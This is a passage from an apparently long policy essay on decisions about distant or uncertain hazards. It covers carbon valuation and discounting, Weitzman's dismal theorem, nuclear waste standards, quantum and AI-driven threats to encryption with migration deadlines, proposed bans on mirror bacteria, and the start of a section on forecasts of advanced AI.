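The second Trump administration went further. New guidance in May 2025 revoked the $190 figure, as Chemnick (2025) reported in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*. In *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, Clark (2025), the White House's acting regulatory chief, told agencies that they should have to put a money value on greenhouse gas emissions in "few to none" of their decisions. He argued that the uncertainties, including the choice of discount rate, were too great. But uncertainty about a harm is a reason to report a range of values rather than leave the harm out, which has the same effect on the total as assuming it is zero.

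In February 2026 EPA revoked its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, along with its emission limits for cars and trucks. Officials said this would save Americans $1.3 trillion. *EPA's Misleading Claim of $1.3 Trillion in Deregulatory 'Savings'* (2026), an article by FactCheck.org, points out that this figure includes only the costs of the limits. Under one EPA estimate that also included other effects such as fuel savings, but not health and climate effects, the repeal could cost Americans $180 billion.

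The official American value of avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide fell from $190 to, in practice, nothing in about a year and a half. The change required an executive order and a four-page memo. A long-term policy is vulnerable if its official justification holds only at a low discount rate, because the next administration can choose a higher one. The policy is safer if its benefits also exceed its costs at a high rate, as the ozone treaty's did.

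### The dismal theorem

All these calculations take the size of the harm as given. In 2009 Weitzman argued that uncertainty about the worst outcomes could matter more than the discount rate. He examined 22 studies of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. He took them to imply about a 5% chance of more than 7°C of warming and a 1% chance of more than 10°C.

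In an endless series of possible disasters, each three times as bad as the one before, whether the expected loss is finite depends on how quickly the probabilities fall. If each disaster is a quarter as likely as the one before, it adds three-quarters as much to the expected loss, and the total approaches a finite limit. If each is half as likely, it adds one and a half times as much, and the total grows without limit, however unlikely the first disaster is. Statisticians say that a distribution has a fat tail when the probability of extreme outcomes falls this slowly.

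Weitzman's result, which he called the "dismal theorem", concerns how much people today should give up to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in the future. In the simplest version, that amount is the average value of c^(−μ), reduced for pure time preference, where c is future consumption as a fraction of today's. He showed that this average is infinite under three main assumptions.

1. The probabilities have a fat tail. Weitzman's reason was that people have to learn about the climate from limited data. Even if the true distribution is a bell curve, someone who has to estimate its width should allow for being wrong about it, which makes extreme outcomes more likely.
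2. Extra consumption becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. The Ramsey formula has this property whenever μ is constant and above zero.
3. Consumption can fall arbitrarily close to zero.

Weitzman accepted that any realistic analysis needs an upper limit on the loss, perhaps based on what people would pay to avoid the end of civilisation. He did not conclude that the world should spend everything it has on cutting emissions, but he worried that the result of the analysis would depend mostly on this limit, which data can do little to settle.

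Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. He objected mainly to the second assumption, which implies that people would pay almost anything to remove a tiny risk. With μ at 2, for example, it would be worth giving up half of all income to remove a one-in-a-million chance that consumption will fall to a millionth of today's level. If the worst outcome is instead a fall to 1% of today's level, removing the one-in-a-million chance is worth about 0.01% of income. Nobody could survive on either level of consumption, so the difference comes from applying a formula to incomes it was never meant to describe. Governments also tolerate small risks of catastrophe, including asteroid impacts, without spending half their national income on them.

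Nordhaus also tested extreme cases in his model, which produced a catastrophe only when high climate sensitivity, steeply rising damage and a failure to cut emissions occurred together. If governments can notice rapid warming and respond in time, the risk of extreme outcomes is smaller than it looks.

Nordhaus is right that the infinity is a product of the assumptions. Weitzman's narrower point about the limit still holds, because an analyst who leaves out the worst outcomes has also chosen a limit, usually without saying so. Better evidence can improve the probability estimates. In 2021 the UN's climate panel judged that climate sensitivity is very likely between 2°C and 5°C, which implies a much lower probability of 10°C than Weitzman had allowed.

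### Radioactive waste: a limit instead of a discount

Some nuclear waste stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years, which is far too long for ordinary discounting to give sensible results. At a discount rate of 1% a year, $1 trillion of harm in 10,000 years is worth much less than a cent today. Even at the 0.1% a year that Stern used to allow for the risk of extinction, it is worth only $46 million.

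American rules on nuclear waste, by contrast, counted a death in the year 9000 as much as one in 1990. In the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, Congress found that the country must take precautions so that the waste does not harm health or the environment "for this or future generations". Three years later, EPA limited how much radioactive material a disposal site could release over 10,000 years. It chose limits that would keep deaths from a large repository below about 1,000 over that period, roughly the risk that the original uranium ore would have posed if nobody had mined it. EPA stopped at 10,000 years because it thought that was long enough to tell good sites from bad ones, but short enough for the geology to stay predictable.

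In 1992, Congress told EPA to follow the National Academy of Sciences' advice when setting a radiation standard for Yucca Mountain, the planned nuclear waste repository in Nevada. The academy's experts found no scientific basis for ending the standard at 10,000 years, since the highest radiation doses might come much later. They thought the site's geology was stable enough to assess for about a million years. EPA kept the 10,000-year limit anyway, and in 2004 a federal appeals court struck it down for departing from the academy's advice.

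EPA's standard, revised in 2008, covers a million years. A person living near the site may receive at most 15 millirem a year for the first 10,000 years and 100 millirem a year after that, about a third of what an average American receives from natural sources. When it proposed a looser limit for the later period, EPA cited the principle that each generation is a trustee for the next but should give near and concrete hazards priority over distant and hypothetical ones. People in the far future get less protection, but the limit loosens only once, whereas under a discount rate it would loosen every year.

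The requirement survived EPA's attempt to limit it to 10,000 years because Congress had written the academy's role into law. Congress could also have written a discount rate into law. The repository was not built, even with the strict standard. Nevada fought the project, the Obama administration abandoned it, and Congress stopped funding it in 2011, so the spent fuel stayed at reactor sites.

Since 2009, the British government has valued a tonne of carbon dioxide mainly by what it costs to meet the national emissions targets, instead of estimating all the future damage the tonne would cause. This value depends much less on the discount rate, but Parliament has to decide how much warming it is willing to help cause.

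## Quantum code-breaking: preparing for a machine with no known date

A large enough quantum computer could break the encryption that protects most of the internet. No such machine is known to exist, and nobody knows when one will. Several governments have set deadlines for replacing that encryption anyway, mainly because spies can copy encrypted data today and read it once somebody builds the machine.

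The machine would break public-key cryptography, which lets two computers that have never been in contact, such as a phone and a bank's server, agree on a secret key over an open line. Computers also use it for digital signatures, which prove that a message or a software update is genuine. The most common systems are RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Anyone who can work out which two prime numbers were multiplied to produce an RSA key's large number can break that key, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer do this for the 617-digit (2,048-bit) numbers in common use.

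In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a way for a quantum computer to factor large numbers by looking for a repeating pattern. For example, the pattern for 15 can come from dividing successive powers of 2 by 15 and keeping the remainders. These are 2, 4, 8, 1, then 2 again, so the pattern repeats every four steps. Raising 2 to half that number gives 2² = 4, and the numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. For a 617-digit number, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find, but a large quantum computer could find it. It could also break elliptic-curve keys in a similar way.

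### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, reduced the timing problem to one comparison. Let x be the number of years an organisation's data must stay secret, y the years it takes to migrate to new encryption, and z the years until somebody has the machine. If x + y > z, an organisation that starts migrating today is already too late to protect all its secrets.

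Suppose a health ministry must keep records secret for 10 years and needs 8 years to migrate to new encryption, and a quantum computer that can break its current encryption will arrive in 15. Migration and the secrecy period add up to 18 years, so the ministry is starting three years late. Records it sends today are safe because they only need to stay secret until year 10. But a record sent in year 7, still under the old encryption, must stay secret until year 17, and a spy who copied it can read it in year 15. To protect all its records, the ministry would have had to start at the end of 2023, before the new encryption standards existed.

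The table shows how many years of the ministry's future messages an attacker could read while they are still sensitive.

| Machine arrives in | Ministry starts now | Ministry starts in 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 8 years of messages | 13 years of messages |
| 15 years | 3 | 8 |
| 18 years | 0 | 5 |
| 20 years | 0 | 3 |
| 23 years | 0 | 0 |

Waiting five years is therefore safe only if the machine arrives at the end of 2049 or later. If it arrives within 18 years, the delay exposes five more years of messages.

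The table assumes that the ministry protects nothing until it finishes the whole migration. If it moved its most sensitive systems within five years, it would protect them just in time for a machine that arrives in 15. Migration cannot protect messages that somebody has already copied.

### When the machine might arrive

Mosca also helps run the longest series of expert surveys on when such a machine will arrive. For the latest edition, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, Mosca and Piani questioned 26 experts from Canada and elsewhere. The survey concerns a machine that could break a 2,048-bit RSA key within 24 hours, according to the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023 Executive Summary*.

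Experts on average put the chance of such a machine within ten years at 28% to 49%, according to Digital Watch's *Experts warn of potential quantum disruption to blockchain security*. The average is a range because the experts choose broad bands of probability, which Mosca and Piani can read cautiously or generously. The middle of the range is about 38%, compared with 31% in the 2023 survey and 27% in 2022.

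If the hazard rate is constant, these figures imply a median arrival date between 10 and 21 years away. Even if the ministry starts today, there is a 45% to 70% chance that the machine arrives too soon, within 18 years. A five-year delay raises the chance that it arrives too soon to between 53% and 79%.

The survey in the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (2024) warrants caution. Its sample of twenty-six people is small, and many of them work on building quantum computers. The report also discloses that both its authors work for evolutionQ, a company that sells protection against quantum attacks.

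Quantum Zeitgeist's *Researchers Forecast 60% Probability of Quantum Threat to Bitcoin Spending* reports a slower forecast, which combines hardware projections with expert opinion and gives a one-in-six chance by 2035, nearly 30% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. The two forecasts differ widely over the next decade. But even with the slower one, a straight line between the 2040 and 2050 figures gives the ministry about a 40% chance of being too late if it starts now, so its decision depends less on which forecast is right than one might expect.

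Estimates of the machine's required size have also fallen. Qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, make frequent errors, so engineers plan to combine hundreds or thousands of physical qubits into each reliable "logical" qubit. Gidney and Ekerå estimated in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (2019) that breaking RSA-2048 would take 20 million physical qubits. Gidney lowered the estimate to under a million in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (2025).

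| Estimate | Logical qubits | Main operations | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 6,200 | 2.6 billion | 20 million | 8 hours |
| 2025 | about 1,400 | 6.5 billion | under 1 million | under a week |

The whole reduction came from better methods, since both estimates assume the same quality of hardware. The 2025 design needs far fewer qubits but performs more operations and takes longer. A machine that needed several days per key would miss the survey's 24-hour limit but would still be very useful to a spy agency.

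Researchers have since published still lower figures. Crypto Valley Journal's *Trump sets US agencies a deadline for post-quantum migration* lists two from March 2026, one of under 500,000 qubits from a Google team and one of roughly 10,000 for a machine built from neutral atoms. The article gives both as estimates for RSA-2048, but the Google figure may be for elliptic-curve keys, which take fewer qubits to break. Neutral-atom machines also run much more slowly than the superconducting ones Gidney assumed.

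This makes it hard to set a trigger like the ones in the Thames plan. New research can cut the estimated number of qubits needed twentyfold, while the sea level at which London floods does not change in this way. If a government had decided in 2019 to begin migrating when somebody built a machine with 2 million qubits, its threshold would have been more than twice the size now thought sufficient. A foreign intelligence service that built such a machine would also have strong reasons to keep it secret.

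### What governments ordered

In May 2022 President Biden set the goal of removing as much of the quantum risk to American government systems as feasible by 2035. NIST, the US standards institute, had been running a public competition for replacement cryptography since 2016, but didn't publish the first three "post-quantum" standards until August 2024. The algorithms in these standards run on ordinary computers and rely on mathematical problems that Shor's method doesn't solve.

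President Trump moved up the deadlines for part of the work in June 2026. Federal agencies must protect key establishment, the step in which two computers agree on a secret key, by the end of 2030 in their most important systems. They have until the end of 2031 for digital signatures. The White House budget office gave agencies 120 days to finalise their migration plans and kept the 2035 deadline for everything else, according to FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans*.

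Protecting keys first makes sense because an attacker can record a key exchange now and break it later, while forging a signature requires a working quantum computer at the time of the forgery. But some devices have signature checks built into their hardware. *Feds: AI firms disclosed 'recent discoveries' on cryptography* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) warned that buying such equipment without quantum-resistant protection could mean replacing it at great cost. From January 2027, new equipment for national security systems must support quantum-resistant algorithms.

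| Authority | Deadline | Requirement or goal |
|---|---|---|
| US agencies | 2030 | New key establishment in the most important systems |
| US agencies | 2031 | New digital signatures in the same systems |
| US agencies | 2035 | Full migration |
| NIST | After 2030 | RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography deprecated |
| NIST | After 2035 | The same algorithms disallowed |
| European Union | 2030 | Critical infrastructure migrated |
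| United Kingdom | 2028 | Large organisations have a plan |
| United Kingdom | 2035 | Migration complete |

NIST's dates come from its final transition report, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). "Deprecated" means organisations may keep using an algorithm if they accept the risk. The rule covers every approved key size (Ivezic, 2026, *NIST IR 8547 Final*), so organisations can't avoid it by choosing a longer RSA key. The EU date is from Techzine's *Should post-quantum encryption be implemented years earlier?* and the British dates are from Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for "Immediate" Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

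Officials give two reasons for these dates. First, the NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later, although nobody outside the intelligence agencies can check how much. Second, NIST has warned that deploying new algorithms throughout the technology sector could take 10 to 20 years, according to Fakti.bg's *Why the World Is Rushing to Change Its Encryption*.

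Even the faster American schedule carries considerable risk. A message sent with the old encryption in late 2030 that must stay secret for ten years is safe only if nobody has the machine before late 2040. Under the slower forecast, there is a nearly 30% chance that someone will have it before then. Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer at the US Department of Energy, told FedScoop that 2031 was "way too late."

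The best-known cost estimate comes from the White House, which told Congress in July 2024 that migrating the government's priority systems, excluding national security systems, would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035. It called the figure highly uncertain. At 3% interest, postponing that spending by five years would save about $1 billion. If federal agencies resembled the ministry in the example, the survey's figures imply at least a 45% chance that the delay would expose five more years of sensitive messages. Waiting would then be justified only if the harm from that exposure was worth less than about $2.2 billion today, which seems low for the communications of the whole US government.

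### Weaknesses found by AI models

The schedules were based on the assumption that the threat was a quantum computer. In 2026, AI models began to find weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption, which is another way to break it.

The first results concerned systems that nobody was relying on. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, reported that one of the company's models had significantly weakened HAWK, a candidate for a post-quantum signature standard. The model had also found a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data once two computers share a key.

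Two of NIST's three replacement standards depend on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. To make the standards efficient, their designers used lattices with extra algebraic structure. On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by its model, that exploits this structure. The algorithm's running time grows much more slowly with the size of the structured parts than cryptographers had believed possible.

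The new attack has had no practical effect so far, because for the key sizes in the standards it is far slower than older attacks that were already impractical. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), even 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the smallest versions. But the group, made up of outside cryptographers, expects somebody to improve the attack soon and can't yet tell whether the improvements will ever threaten the standards.

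Two days later the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it, but the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their migration at once. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice result and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

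Neither the agencies nor the companies have named the vulnerable systems or described how much computing an attack would need, so the public cannot yet verify how urgent the threat is. The companies could gain from making their models look powerful, but the discovery has some outside confirmation. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called it new and valid, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. However, Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts see no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption. Both accounts can be true, since a real weakness can still be far from a usable attack.

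The findings have already affected migration plans, although the mandated deadlines haven't moved. NIST (2026) urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their migration. It also promised a faster timetable for retiring the old algorithms but gave no dates, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought the migration of their own systems forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. This suggests that migration time, y in Mosca's inequality, may be a matter of months for a modern software company, though an electricity grid full of old equipment can't migrate that fast.

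In the inequality, z must now mean the time until anyone can break the encryption by any method. Suppose the chance of a quantum computer within ten years is 28%, and the chance of a practical mathematical attack in the same period is 10% (an invented figure). If these events are independent, the chance of at least one is 35%.

A mathematical attack could also come with much less warning than a quantum computer, which takes years and a great deal of equipment to build. An attack that works on ordinary computers needs no new hardware, so it could be usable within days of its discovery.

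### The case for going slower

Sceptics are right that quantum hardware has a long way to go. According to Matishak and Martin, some critics of Anthropic's lattice announcement pointed out that quantum computers are still years from use outside research laboratories. The Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary* also describes current processors as far too small, but says there is no known fundamental barrier.

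For a lot of data, this is a good reason not to hurry. If a message has to stay secret for one year and migration takes eight, the total is nine years, so an organisation could wait six more and still be safe from a machine that arrives in 15. Slow progress on hardware is much less reassuring for medical records, diplomatic cables or the names of informants, which may be sensitive for decades. The sensible response is to sort data by how long it must stay secret, which the American deadlines do roughly by putting the most important systems first. The AI findings weaken the case for waiting even with short-lived data, because slow progress on quantum hardware gives no protection against a mathematical attack.

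The replacements are also newer than RSA, which has survived almost fifty years of public attempts to break it. SIKE, one of the candidates, reached a late round of NIST's competition for post-quantum standards before two researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium broke it in 2022. According to Techzine, the attack took 62 minutes and didn't require a quantum computer. A government that had rushed to adopt SIKE would have made its secrets easier to steal.

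The usual answer is a hybrid scheme, in which two computers combine a key from the old encryption method with one from the new, so that an attacker has to break both. SIKE's failure would have left users of such a scheme no worse off than before. The Cryptography Incident Review Group recommends hybrids built on different mathematics, along with the highest security level each application can support. It also wants NIST to standardise more alternatives, even less efficient ones, so that one discovery can't undermine all the standards.

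Hybrids offer less protection if AI models find flaws in the old and new methods at the same time. But the lattice result is a poor reason to stay with RSA. Daniele Micciancio, a cryptographer at the University of California, San Diego, noted in The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* that breaking RSA takes far fewer quantum resources than the new attack on lattices.

The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is still choosing replacements for its current ones. A flaw found after every bank and power station has adopted a new code could do far more harm than one found while the code is still a candidate. Green's argument supports testing the new standards thoroughly before they are widely adopted. It also assumes that some problems will remain too hard for AI to solve.

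Organisations can prepare for further surprises by making their encryption easy to replace, which engineers call crypto-agility. They list where they use each encryption algorithm, then separate the encryption from the rest of their software so that they can switch algorithms without rebuilding everything. This measure is robust, meaning it is worth taking whether the quantum computer comes soon, late or never, because it also helps against mathematical attacks and flaws in the new standards.

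Cost is a more serious objection for some organisations than for others. The internet company Cloudflare has found that 73% of human traffic through its network already uses post-quantum encryption, according to Fakti.bg. A few browser makers and network companies could make that change for almost everyone through software updates. The remaining systems include equipment that nobody can update remotely, much of it owned by organisations with little money to spare. Chris Hickman, chief security officer of the security company Keyfactor, warned in The Free Press Journal that these organisations and the operators of critical infrastructure may struggle to move fast enough. A deadline won't help them much unless someone also pays for new equipment.

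## Mirror bacteria: stopping a technology before it exists

Governments replacing their encryption assume that somebody will eventually build a large quantum computer. By contrast, 38 scientists proposed in December 2024 to prevent anyone from ever creating mirror bacteria, which don't exist yet and would be made from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Several of the scientists had once hoped to create one.

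Many biological molecules can take two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth almost always uses the same form of each, with right-handed building blocks in DNA and left-handed ones in proteins. Enzymes, immune cells and viruses recognise molecules largely by their shape, so a mirror molecule often fits them poorly. Evolution can't produce a mirror organism, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse every molecule at once, but a laboratory might be able to.

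Single mirror molecules are already useful because the body breaks them down slowly. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, more than 20 approved medicines contain at least one right-handed amino acid. Unlike these molecules, a mirror bacterium could reproduce.

### How a mirror bacterium could cause harm

The *Science* paper *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) and its 299-page technical report set out the danger of mirror bacteria. Their worst case depends on five steps.

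1. The bacterium grows outside the laboratory. Some common bacteria grow well on nutrients that have no handedness, and these occur both in the wild and inside animals. Mirror versions could live on the same nutrients, though they would struggle to use many others.
2. It gets past the immune system. Ordinary bacteria regularly slip through the skin, gut and lungs, and the body normally kills them. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted the cutting-up that helps immune cells recognise an invader, and they did not reliably trigger antibodies.
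3. It makes the host ill. Bacteria that multiply unchecked in internal tissues would probably do harm and might kill.
4. It spreads. The viruses that attack ordinary bacteria couldn't infect a mirror one, and many microscopic predators might be unable to eat it. Infected animals would carry it to new places.
5. Countermeasures fail. Doctors might protect some people, but nobody could treat every wild plant and animal.

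The evidence for the second step comes from single molecules, since nobody has a whole mirror bacterium to test. The later steps are mostly inferred from known biology. Scientists at a British government roundtable in January 2025 pointed out that the mismatch might also make the bacterium less harmful, for instance by stopping it from invading cells. The Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025), which summarises the meeting, describes the balance between the two effects as unknown and notes that some current antibiotics would work against an infection. Experts at a workshop that September disagreed about how great a threat mirror cells would pose in natural environments, according to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026).

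Adamala and colleagues admit that their analysis is uncertain. They say they cannot rule out that mirror bacteria would cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They also say that most of them began as sceptics.

### How far off it is

The paper puts the ability to create mirror life at least a decade away. Two of its authors later gave a range of 10 to 30 years in Think Global Health, while the British roundtable thought it was at least decades off. Scientists would have to make all the necessary parts in mirror form. They would also have to create a living cell from non-living parts, which nobody has done even with ordinary molecules. In 2026 a team at the University of Minnesota came closer with "SpudCell", an assembly of ordinary chemicals that copied its own genome, grew and divided for a few generations.

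The date also depends on funding. *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) suggests that a concerted effort costing $500 million to $1 billion might bring it forward. The only American grants for mirror life that the Congressional Research Service (2025) lists date from 2019 and came to nearly $4 million, less than 1% of even the lower figure. According to the warning, nobody is known to be still pursuing the goal. Without a sponsor, a mirror bacterium may never be made.

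### The case for acting a decade early

Adamala and colleagues asked governments not to permit research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for it. They also wanted to stop anyone from making either of two major components, a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They suggested considering a system to monitor purchases of the chemical building blocks of mirror DNA. They wanted no new restrictions on other work with mirror molecules, and thought most research on ordinary synthetic cells should continue.

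It is unusually easy to give up a technology when almost nobody depends on it. Cuéllar and colleagues contrast mirror life with nuclear weapons. When governments resolved in January 1946 to set up a UN commission on atomic energy, the United States had already used the bomb, and many countries did not want to renounce it. No army or company relies on mirror bacteria. The scientists with the most to lose were also willing to stop. According to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, the people who signed the warning included recipients of the 2019 grants. A decade later, they might have had laboratories, students and investors to protect.

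In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge explained why such chances are rare. Nobody can foresee a technology's harms while it is young and easy to change, and by the time the harms are obvious, too much depends on it to change it easily. Mirror bacteria may be an exception because scientists could work out a plausible mechanism of harm from existing biology.

However, the benefits are also hard to foresee, and few people may have a stake in mirror bacteria simply because nobody has found a good use for them. The most plausible use is to produce mirror medicines. Adamala and colleagues say chemists can make such molecules in other ways. The British roundtable was less satisfied, since chemists can't yet make some of the most promising ones in large quantities. A ban would therefore rule out a possible way to make these medicines, although better chemistry could reduce that loss.

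Waiting for a warning sign, as planners do on the Thames, would be dangerous here. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, expect few reliable signs before the first mirror bacterium is created. Researchers could make that bacterium dependent on a nutrient found only in the laboratory, but other people could then remove the safeguard fairly easily or copy the method without it. A release could not be undone, whereas a ban is easy to lift if later research is reassuring.

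Diplomacy also takes a long time. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, 24 years after the UN resolution. Suppose mirror bacteria become feasible between 10 and 30 years after the 2024 warning, with each year equally likely. A treaty that took 24 years from the warning would have a 70% chance of coming too late. One that took 13 years, the time from the first ozone hypothesis to the Montreal Protocol, would have a 15% chance.

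### Many statements and one rule

Most responses so far have no legal force. After a meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement saying that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows it would not pose severe risks. Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety examined the 2024 analysis and supported its main findings. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium. The World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life*, published in February 2026, describes a "window of opportunity" but sets no rules. A month later, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called for a global forum to define red lines.

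These endorsements are less independent than they look. Eleven of the *Science* paper's authors advise the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that requested the National Academies workshop and helped arrange several international conferences. The German review is better evidence because it examined the argument separately.

Funders have more practical power. Several US funders have said they will not pay for research aimed at creating mirror life, according to *Danger in the mirror* in The Biologist. Britain's main public research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse. These policies are voluntary, and another funder could still pay for the research.

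The clearest binding rule is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). On 20 July 2026 it barred federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous. A footnote places the creation of mirror organisms in this category. Researchers and institutions that break the policy can lose their federal funding and become ineligible for new life-science funds for up to five years.

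The rule has large gaps. It does not ban privately funded work, and according to the policy, stopping all such research in the United States would require new legislation. It generally allows purely computational work. It names mirror organisms but not the mirror genomes and protein sets that Adamala and colleagues wanted to prevent. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to explain how they will apply it. A later president could also withdraw it, as President Trump did with his predecessor's discount rate.

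No worldwide ban exists. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, has convened an international Mirror Life Policy Working Group that includes several members from Chinese institutions. The group has not yet published its recommendations.

### An unproven danger

Critics can fairly say that governments are being asked to ban something based on a theory. The request also goes further than the Rio version of the precautionary principle, because it would prohibit an activity until someone shows it is safe.

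Researchers cannot settle the matter by experiment without making the dangerous organism, but they can narrow the uncertainty. Participants in the National Academies workshop suggested exposing animals or lab-grown tissue to agreed mirror components and measuring the immune response. If immune systems dealt with these components easily, the case for a ban would weaken.

A ban on mirror bacteria could be justified even if the catastrophe is unlikely. Suppose that giving them up permanently would cost the world $100 billion, an invented figure set deliberately high, and that the catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people. At the $1.6 million per life that NASA's asteroid team used, those deaths would be a loss of $1,280 trillion. The ban would then be worth its cost if it lowered the chance of the catastrophe by at least one in 12,800.

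Suppose a catastrophe requires five things: somebody builds the bacterium, it escapes, it survives outdoors, immune systems fail to detect it, and it spreads worldwide. If each has a one in five chance once the previous ones have happened, the chance of catastrophe is about one in 3,100. A ban that prevented only a third of these catastrophes would still be worthwhile.

Almost any imagined catastrophe can pass a test like this if it is big enough, which is a good reason not to rely on the test alone. The case against making mirror bacteria is stronger because experiments support part of the mechanism of harm and the known benefits are small. It has convinced some defenders of risky research. The microbiologists Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall concluded in June 2026 that making mirror organisms fails their test for dangerous experiments. Wain-Hobson, who opposes gain-of-function research,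 describes the pair in *More tedium to call out* as fierce supporters of it.

### Useful chemistry

A badly drafted ban could block a lot of useful research. At the National Academies workshop, the bioethicist Alta Charo recalled that American bans on fetal tissue research in the 1970s often also covered embryo research, because legislators had defined a fetus as anything from a fertilised egg onwards. A ban on all "mirror life research" could similarly stop work on medicines and on mirror DNA as a durable way to store data.

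The usual reply is to restrict only self-replication and the last components needed for it. The British roundtable suggested a limit on the length of mirror DNA, which would permit the short strands used in medicine but not a whole genome. Such a limit might still obstruct data storage, which can need long strands.

The hardest case is the mirror ribosome. Cells use ribosomes to make proteins, so a mirror ribosome could be very useful for producing mirror medicines, but it could also be a big step towards a mirror cell. Some scientists want to prohibit making one, while others expect that serious obstacles would remain between a mirror ribosome and a living organism. This disagreement matters more than the broad consensus against mirror bacteria, because a ban that halts research too early sacrifices useful work, while waiting too long leaves little time to react.

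A moratorium also needs criteria for lifting it. Charo argued that without them, it is really a prohibition. Adamala and colleagues would change their minds if "compelling evidence" appeared, but they do not say how much evidence would be enough.

### Publicity and enforcement

Publishing the warning may have given the idea to someone who wants to cause as much harm as possible. Kalra and colleagues reply that secrecy is not feasible because the materials and skills are available around the world, and that it could make rival governments suspect each other of working on a weapon. A confidential warning would also have missed many of the scientists who might have tried to build a mirror cell. Publicity is a reasonable risk while nobody can build the organism, but that defence will weaken as the technology gets cheaper.

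Enforcement is a more serious problem. UNESCO's committee cannot enforce its moratorium, and even the treaty against biological weapons offers limited assurance that countries comply. The Soviet Union secretly pursued such weapons after the treaty banned them.

A ban can work without catching every violation. Without public grants, willing colleagues or an easy source of materials, a small group would struggle to complete a project that might cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A government could afford the project but would have little reason to want a weapon that might kill its own people and crops. Kalra and colleagues warn that some governments might still believe they could control such a weapon. They recommend that the United States work with China in particular, and that it promise not to develop mirror life even if it suspects another country of doing so.

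These barriers will probably get lower. The scientists want most research on ordinary synthetic cells to continue, and if it succeeds, only one of the two missing achievements will remain. Preventing mirror bacteria would then depend almost entirely on the restrictions on mirror components.

### Where early restriction can work

This reasoning works only if the path to the hazard is narrow and recognisable, so that a government can block the last few steps without stopping related work, and if few people yet have much to lose from blocking it. Few of the other hazards meet both conditions. CFCs came from a small number of factories, but whole industries already used them. Carbon dioxide meets neither condition. The steps towards a large quantum computer are fairly recognisable, but governments and companies are investing heavily in building one. Proposals to ban superintelligent AI, which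 a later section describes, depend on the same two conditions.

Mirror bacteria may not meet the second condition for long. If drug companies come to rely on mirror ribosomes, they will have a commercial reason to oppose restrictions on making them, even though mirror ribosomes could also lead to a mirror cell.

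## Forecasts of advanced AI and the evidence behind them

Nobody has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), so forecasters have no base rate to start from. They survey AI researchers, question expert panels, pool predictions on public websites or extrapolate trends in AI capabilities. The results differ by decades. In spring 2026, the median answer from a large expert panel was 2050. In November, a group of forecasters gave similar AI roughly even odds of arriving before 2028.

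### Asking researchers

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It mainly asks them when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the median forecast was 2047.

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, describes how analysts turn these answers into a date. They fit a smooth curve to each person's three points, then combine everyone's curves into one. Both steps require judgment, because analysts must choose the shape of the curves and the way to combine them.

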